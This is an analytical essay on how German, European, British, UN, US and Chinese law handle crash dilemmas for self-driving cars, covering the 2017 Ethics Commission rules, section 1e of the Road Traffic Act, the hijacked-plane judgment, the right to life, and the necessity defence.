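The German transport minister set up an Ethics Commission in 2016. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They published 20 rules in June 2017, and the federal government sent these to parliament with its own action plan (Bundesregierung, 2017).

Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority when danger is unavoidable. Engineers must program the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission recognized that property damage can also hurt people, for example if a tanker leaks or a city loses its electricity. But it kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it works in most cases, whereas no car could yet predict such consequences reliably. When no person is in danger, the Commission would generally put higher animals above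 property.

Rule 8 concerns "genuine dilemmatic decisions", such as a choice between one life and another. The Commission thought that these depend too much on the particular situation to be clearly standardised, or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. It defined a dilemma as a forced choice between two evils that cannot be weighed against each other. This definition is closer to incomparability than to a moral dilemma in the strict sense.

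In one of its examples, which resembles the tunnel, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can either hit them or go over the cliff. A human driver could choose to sacrifice herself, but a programmer would be making that choice for somebody else. The Commission worried that it would be too paternalistic for the state to prescribe the answer. This is a fair worry, but if the state prescribes nothing, the manufacturer will choose instead, and the passenger will still have no more say.

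Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another and bars the people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. Under the rule, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

That last provision is hard to reconcile with rule 8 and with the ban on offsetting, because a car programmed to reduce the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person to avoid hitting two. The Commission answered that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the program reduces every road user's risk equally, then at the time engineers write it, it is in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though it will injure a few.

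The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally can rule out a policy that saves lives overall. Suppose a car must hit either a group of five or a person walking alone, whoever it hits will die, and each is in the car's lane half the time. If the car always stays in its lane, all six people have a 50% chance of dying. If it always spares the group, the person alone is certain to die. Sparing the group cuts the risk from 50% to about 17% for someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people, but doubles it for someone who always walks alone.

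The Commission then refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It did think a car might be allowed to take the option that would kill the fewest people when several are already in immediate danger, but its members could not fully agree and asked for more research.

The most coherent reading is that a car may reduce the number of victims among people who are already in danger, but may not turn towards someone who is safe. Rule 8 then means only that no such program will be beyond doubt. But it is unclear who counts as already in danger. Kirchmair applies the exception to a case that the jurist Josef Kohler described in 1915, in which a driver who cannot stop will kill someone whether he goes straight on, left or right. Yet the people to the left and right are in danger only because he might steer towards them, and the same is true of the lone workman in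 Foot's tram case. If they all count as already in danger, the ban on offsetting forbids very little.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The government's plan of August 2017 promised to make three principles binding. Cars should avoid dilemmas as far as possible, preventing injury should come before preventing property damage, and nobody should classify people by personal features. The list did not include the ban on offsetting victims.

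The 2021 statute has the same gap. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill that parliament passed almost unchanged, added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under paragraph 2, number 2, a self-driving car must obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers and must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

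- (a) its design must aim at avoiding and reducing harm;
- (b) if it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider how important each is, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
- (c) if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not give any of them extra weight because of personal characteristics.

A "legal interest" is something the law protects, such as life, health or property. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) adds that if a car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not put the occupants' protection above theirs. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first.

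| Conflict | Rule in German law |
|---|---|
| A person's life or a parked car | Life comes first |
| A dog or a parked car | The car must consider their importance, but the order is not fixed |
| A child or an adult | Age must not count |
| A passenger or a pedestrian | The pedestrian must not rank below the passenger |
| One person or five | No express rule |

This ranking is strict at the top, but it doesn't settle conflicts between one life and another. Parliament excluded some reasons for choosing between people but did not provide a reason to use instead. In the tunnel case, the car may not save the passenger on the ground that passengers come first, but the law also doesn't require it to drive her into the wall.

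The government explained that it could not regulate individual dilemmas because any list would be incomplete, so an abstract rule was better. This is a good reason not to list every possible crash, but it does not explain why the law has no rule about the number of lives at stake. "Save the greater number" and "never count lives" are both as abstract as the rules parliament adopted.

The ranking is also less strict in practice than it sounds. The ordinance requires the car to recognise people, animals and objects, predict their movements, and weigh the risks to every legal interest affected. The Commission accepted that some risk is unavoidable, and wrote that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom. But neither the section nor the ordinance sets a limit on how much risk to a person the car may take to save a dog. The only number in the ordinance's provision on weighing risks is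 the maximum deceleration the car should assume for moving vehicles, 10 metres per second squared.

The ordinance is clearer on swerving. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that does not endanger its occupants or anyone else. This resembles the duty-of-care approach of D'Amato and colleagues. In the earlier example with a pedestrian, a motorcyclist and a stone wall, both swerves would endanger somebody, so this provision does not require either, but it does not clearly forbid them.

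German law also covers the slower version of the blocked lane. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve it remotely. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must not carry it out. A car that could get past the van only illegally would therefore stop and wait for approval, whereas the example rulebook of Censi and colleagues gives priority to getting past. Asking a person is close to what Chang recommends for hard choices. The ordinance also requires the operator to promptly remove a stopped car that endangers or obstructs traffic.

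The law prevents some conflicts by allowing the cars to drive only in areas that the authorities have approved. The German federal government suggested that places with ungated level crossings might be unsuitable. Marcus recommended this kind of prevention.

These rules remained in place after parliament's changes in spring 2026. In March the Bundestag passed the bill *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), whose stated aim for automated driving was to update the terminology. The ordinance, as amended that May, still requires manufacturers to follow section 1e when they weigh risks.

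### The hijacked plane

The ban on offsetting goes back to a judgment about terrorism. Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if this was the only way to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects. This would breach their right to life and article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which makes human dignity inviolable. It made no difference that they would probably die soon anyway. The Court saw no such breach of dignity if only the hijackers were on board, because they were responsible for the danger and could end it.

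Most German legal scholars conclude that the state may never offset lives against each other. On this view, the constitution already settles the question that the statute seems to leave open, and a regulator could not approve a car programmed to kill one person to save five. The government wrote that any legal rule for dilemmas must respect dignity and the right to life.

Kirchmair thinks the comparison with the plane is misleading. An order to shoot down the plane targets particular people and will almost certainly kill them. A carmaker writes a general program years ahead, for crashes in which the victims are unknown and may survive. Road users also share the risks of traffic in a way that airline passengers and spectators in a stadium do not.

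These differences are important, but they do not cover every case. When a car's software detects five people ahead and one on the pavement, the choice affects particular people, even if nobody knows their names. Swerving cannot be defended on the ground that the death of the person on the pavement is only a side effect and not a means of saving the others, because the same was true of the airline passengers. Shooting down the plane would have saved the people on the ground just as well if it had been empty. The judgment is therefore a serious obstacle to a rule that makes a car swerve into someone who is almost certain to die, but a much weaker objection to a rule that compares small risks.

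### Does human rights law favour saving the greater number?

Kirchmair thinks the main test outside Germany should be article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. It forbids states to take life except in narrow circumstances, and requires them to take reasonable precautions against deadly dangers. States must regulate road traffic, for instance by limiting drivers' blood alcohol. Kirchmair argues that a state that knows cars will face these choices must regulate the choices too, and cannot leave them to manufacturers.

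He also argues that a state cannot avoid responsibility by choosing one policy over another. It shares responsibility for the deaths of the smaller group if it requires cars to save the greater number, and it lets more people die if it forbids this. Choosing at random would lead to more deaths than saving the greater number, and a rule that the car must never change course would let a larger group die whenever one was ahead. He concludes that article 2 neither requires nor forbids a rule to save the greater number, but that the duty to protect life may favour one.

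Kirchmair's best legal support comes from *Finogenov v. Russia*, a case about the Moscow theatre siege of 2002. Russian forces pumped gas into the building to overpower terrorists, and many hostages died. The European Court of Human Rights held that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving, though it did find a violation in the poor planning of the rescue. The case supports the idea that a state may impose a deadly risk to save lives. But as Kirchmair concedes, the Russian authorities were trying to save the same people they endangered. By contrast, a pedestrian killed when a car swerves onto the pavement gains nothing from the swerve.

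He also argues that the law already takes the number of lives into account, since it punishes genocide differently from murder. The argument is weak, because genocide is defined by the intent to destroy a group, not by the number of victims.

The opposing reading begins with the text of Article 2, which lists the purposes for which a state may use deadly force: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and putting down a riot. Killing a pedestrian in the way of a swerving car serves none of these purposes. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger argues that a state therefore may not write into an algorithm the option that kills the fewest people, and that doing so would also violate human dignity under Austrian law. Other Austrian lawyers disagree. Kirchmair admits that the listed exceptions do not apply, and that only a ruling from the European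 Court is likely to settle the matter.

His argument is convincing for ordinary risks. If a state may set speed limits, it may surely also require a car to prefer a 1% chance of hitting one person to a 1% chance of hitting five. But he suggests that the duty to protect life could favour the larger group even when the smaller one is almost certain to die. In that case, his point that crashes involve probabilities and not targeted killings no longer supports his argument. A duty to take reasonable precautions is also a weak basis for requiring a car to kill someone who was safe.

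### Rules elsewhere

European Union law is similar to Germany's. Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, forbids a car to weigh people by personal characteristics when it must put one life or another at risk. It also forbids giving people outside the car lower priority than those inside. The car must brake or swerve to avoid foreseeable collisions and to "minimise risks" to everyone. Kirchmair notes that this requirement could be read as obliging the car to save the larger group, but that it could also be read as imposing no such duty.

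The regulation adds that the car should consider how vulnerable other road users are. This makes sense when the choice is between a cyclist and the driver of an SUV. But a child is more vulnerable than an adult partly because of age, which is a personal characteristic. Engineers can probably satisfy both provisions by considering the type of road user and not the individual, but that leaves open whether a helmet may count.

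The regulation does not yet cover a mass market. *Autonomes Fahren*, a May 2026 briefing by the German parliament's research service, reports that manufacturers can get EU-wide approval for such vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be acceptably safe and have an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. In 2025 the government said it aimed to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

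This standard sets a level of performance, not an order of values. It is useful for ordinary driving, because engineers can compare a fleet's crash record with that of good human drivers. It is much less useful in the tunnel case, where a careful and competent driver might make either choice. A fleet could also meet the standard on average while shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians, so the safety principles would need to address that separately.

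The United Nations vehicle rules, which many countries apply, take a similar approach. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the system to prevent any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and refers to what a competent and careful human driver could avoid. If the car can safely avoid a collision without causing another, it must do so. This settles what the car must do when the neighbouring lane is empty, but not when somebody is in it. UN working groups also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, scheduled for adoption in June 2026, which relies heavily on manufacturers showing that their systems are safe.

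In 2023, Kirchmair found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas in the United States. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, but does not rank the people the car might endanger on the way. Later changes have mostly concerned other matters. The federal framework of April 2025 dealt with crash reporting and exemptions from vehicle standards, and a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. American companies therefore have more freedom than German ones to choose an order of values, although they may have to defend it in court after a crash.

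China regulates self-driving cars mainly through an approval process. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (Chen and Liu, 2025) explains that manufacturers need permission from the industry ministry before their mass-produced cars can use public roads, and that cities such as Beijing add their own rules. Article 1002 of the Civil Code protects everyone's right to life, but it doesn't establish whose life takes priority when two people both have that right. Chinese scholars disagree about whether to put passengers first, put pedestrians first, or choose at random.

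Chen and Liu lean towards protecting pedestrians over passengers. A robotaxi company owes its passenger a contractual duty of care, but that duty only requires it to do what it can, and does not permit it to kill someone outside. They also want people to make the final decision wherever possible. They imagine a father in the car who would rather die than hit his son, and an algorithm that saves the father against his will. The example shows how a fixed rule can produce a terrible result, but a passenger will rarely have time to overrule the algorithm.

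### When two laws conflict

Lawyers have long used three maxims to decide which of two conflicting norms applies. A higher norm defeats a lower one, a specific norm defeats a general one, and a later norm defeats an earlier one. The maxims can themselves conflict. For example, a new general rule about passing stationary vehicles would not normally repeal an older rule about school buses, because courts presume that legislators meant the special rule to survive.

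Under the first maxim, the German court could strike down part of the Aviation Security Act because the constitution ranks above an ordinary statute. A car cannot perform that kind of review on the road, so its makers have to check beforehand that each rule in the software is valid. Regulators have to check that their own rules respect the constitution.

The second is much more useful to engineers, because traffic law is full of specific rules that override general ones. In the German road traffic regulations, a police officer's signals take precedence over all other rules, traffic lights over right-of-way signs, and signs over the general rules of the road. A programmer can copy this order into a rulebook.

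Sometimes two rules conflict and neither is a special case of the other. A driver must stay behind the line at a red light, for example, but must also clear the way for an ambulance with its siren on. Someone then has to rank the rules or write an exception.

The third maxim matters mostly for keeping software up to date. If a city lowers a speed limit, the new limit applies even if the car's map still shows the old one. Similarly, under German law, temporary yellow lane markings at roadworks override the white ones.

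These maxims can remove many normative conflicts before a car ever meets them, but not symmetrical ones like the tunnel.

### Necessity

Necessity is a defence for someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. German law recognises it even for minor traffic offences. A driver who crosses a solid line into an empty lane to avoid hitting a child acts lawfully, because the child's safety clearly outweighs the rule about the line. Engineers can program this fairly easily, as the urgent version of the blocked lane showed.

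The defence is much harder to make when the greater harm is a larger number of deaths. In the English case of *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive, and the court rejected necessity as a defence to murder. The Model Penal Code, an influential American proposal, is more permissive. Its drafters thought necessity could justify flooding a farm to save a whole town, even when the person who floods it knows that the people on the farm will die.

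German law distinguishes justified acts, which are lawful, from excused acts, which remain unlawful but for which the law does not blame the person who did them. Section 34 of the Criminal Code justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, and most German lawyers think that no number of lives can outweigh another life. Section 35 excuses some people who break the law to save their own life or that of a relative or someone close to them. Courts and scholars have also considered excuses beyond the statute. In 1951 the jurist Hans Welzel imagined a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a crowded passenger train, killing three workers, and he thought the official was not culpable.

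The Commission treated Welzel's case as the legal version of the trolley problem. Kirchmair objects that Welzel asked whether to punish one man afterwards, whereas a regulator has to decide beforehand what thousands of cars should do. Rule 8 contains much the same warning. An excuse depends on the pressure a person was under, and an engineer writing software is under no such pressure. A carmaker also cannot use the excuse for saving oneself to justify putting its customers first, since its own life is not at stake.

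A car's rules can therefore be based partly on justification, but not on excuse. The distinction still matters after a crash, because the Commission held that it is always a wrong in law when a self-driving car kills or seriously injures someone, even if the manufacturer is not to blame. It compared the car to an airbag that goes off by mistake and kills a driver. The death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such accidents. The victim of a self-driving car may still receive compensation, because German law makes the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, liable for the injuries it causes even without fault.
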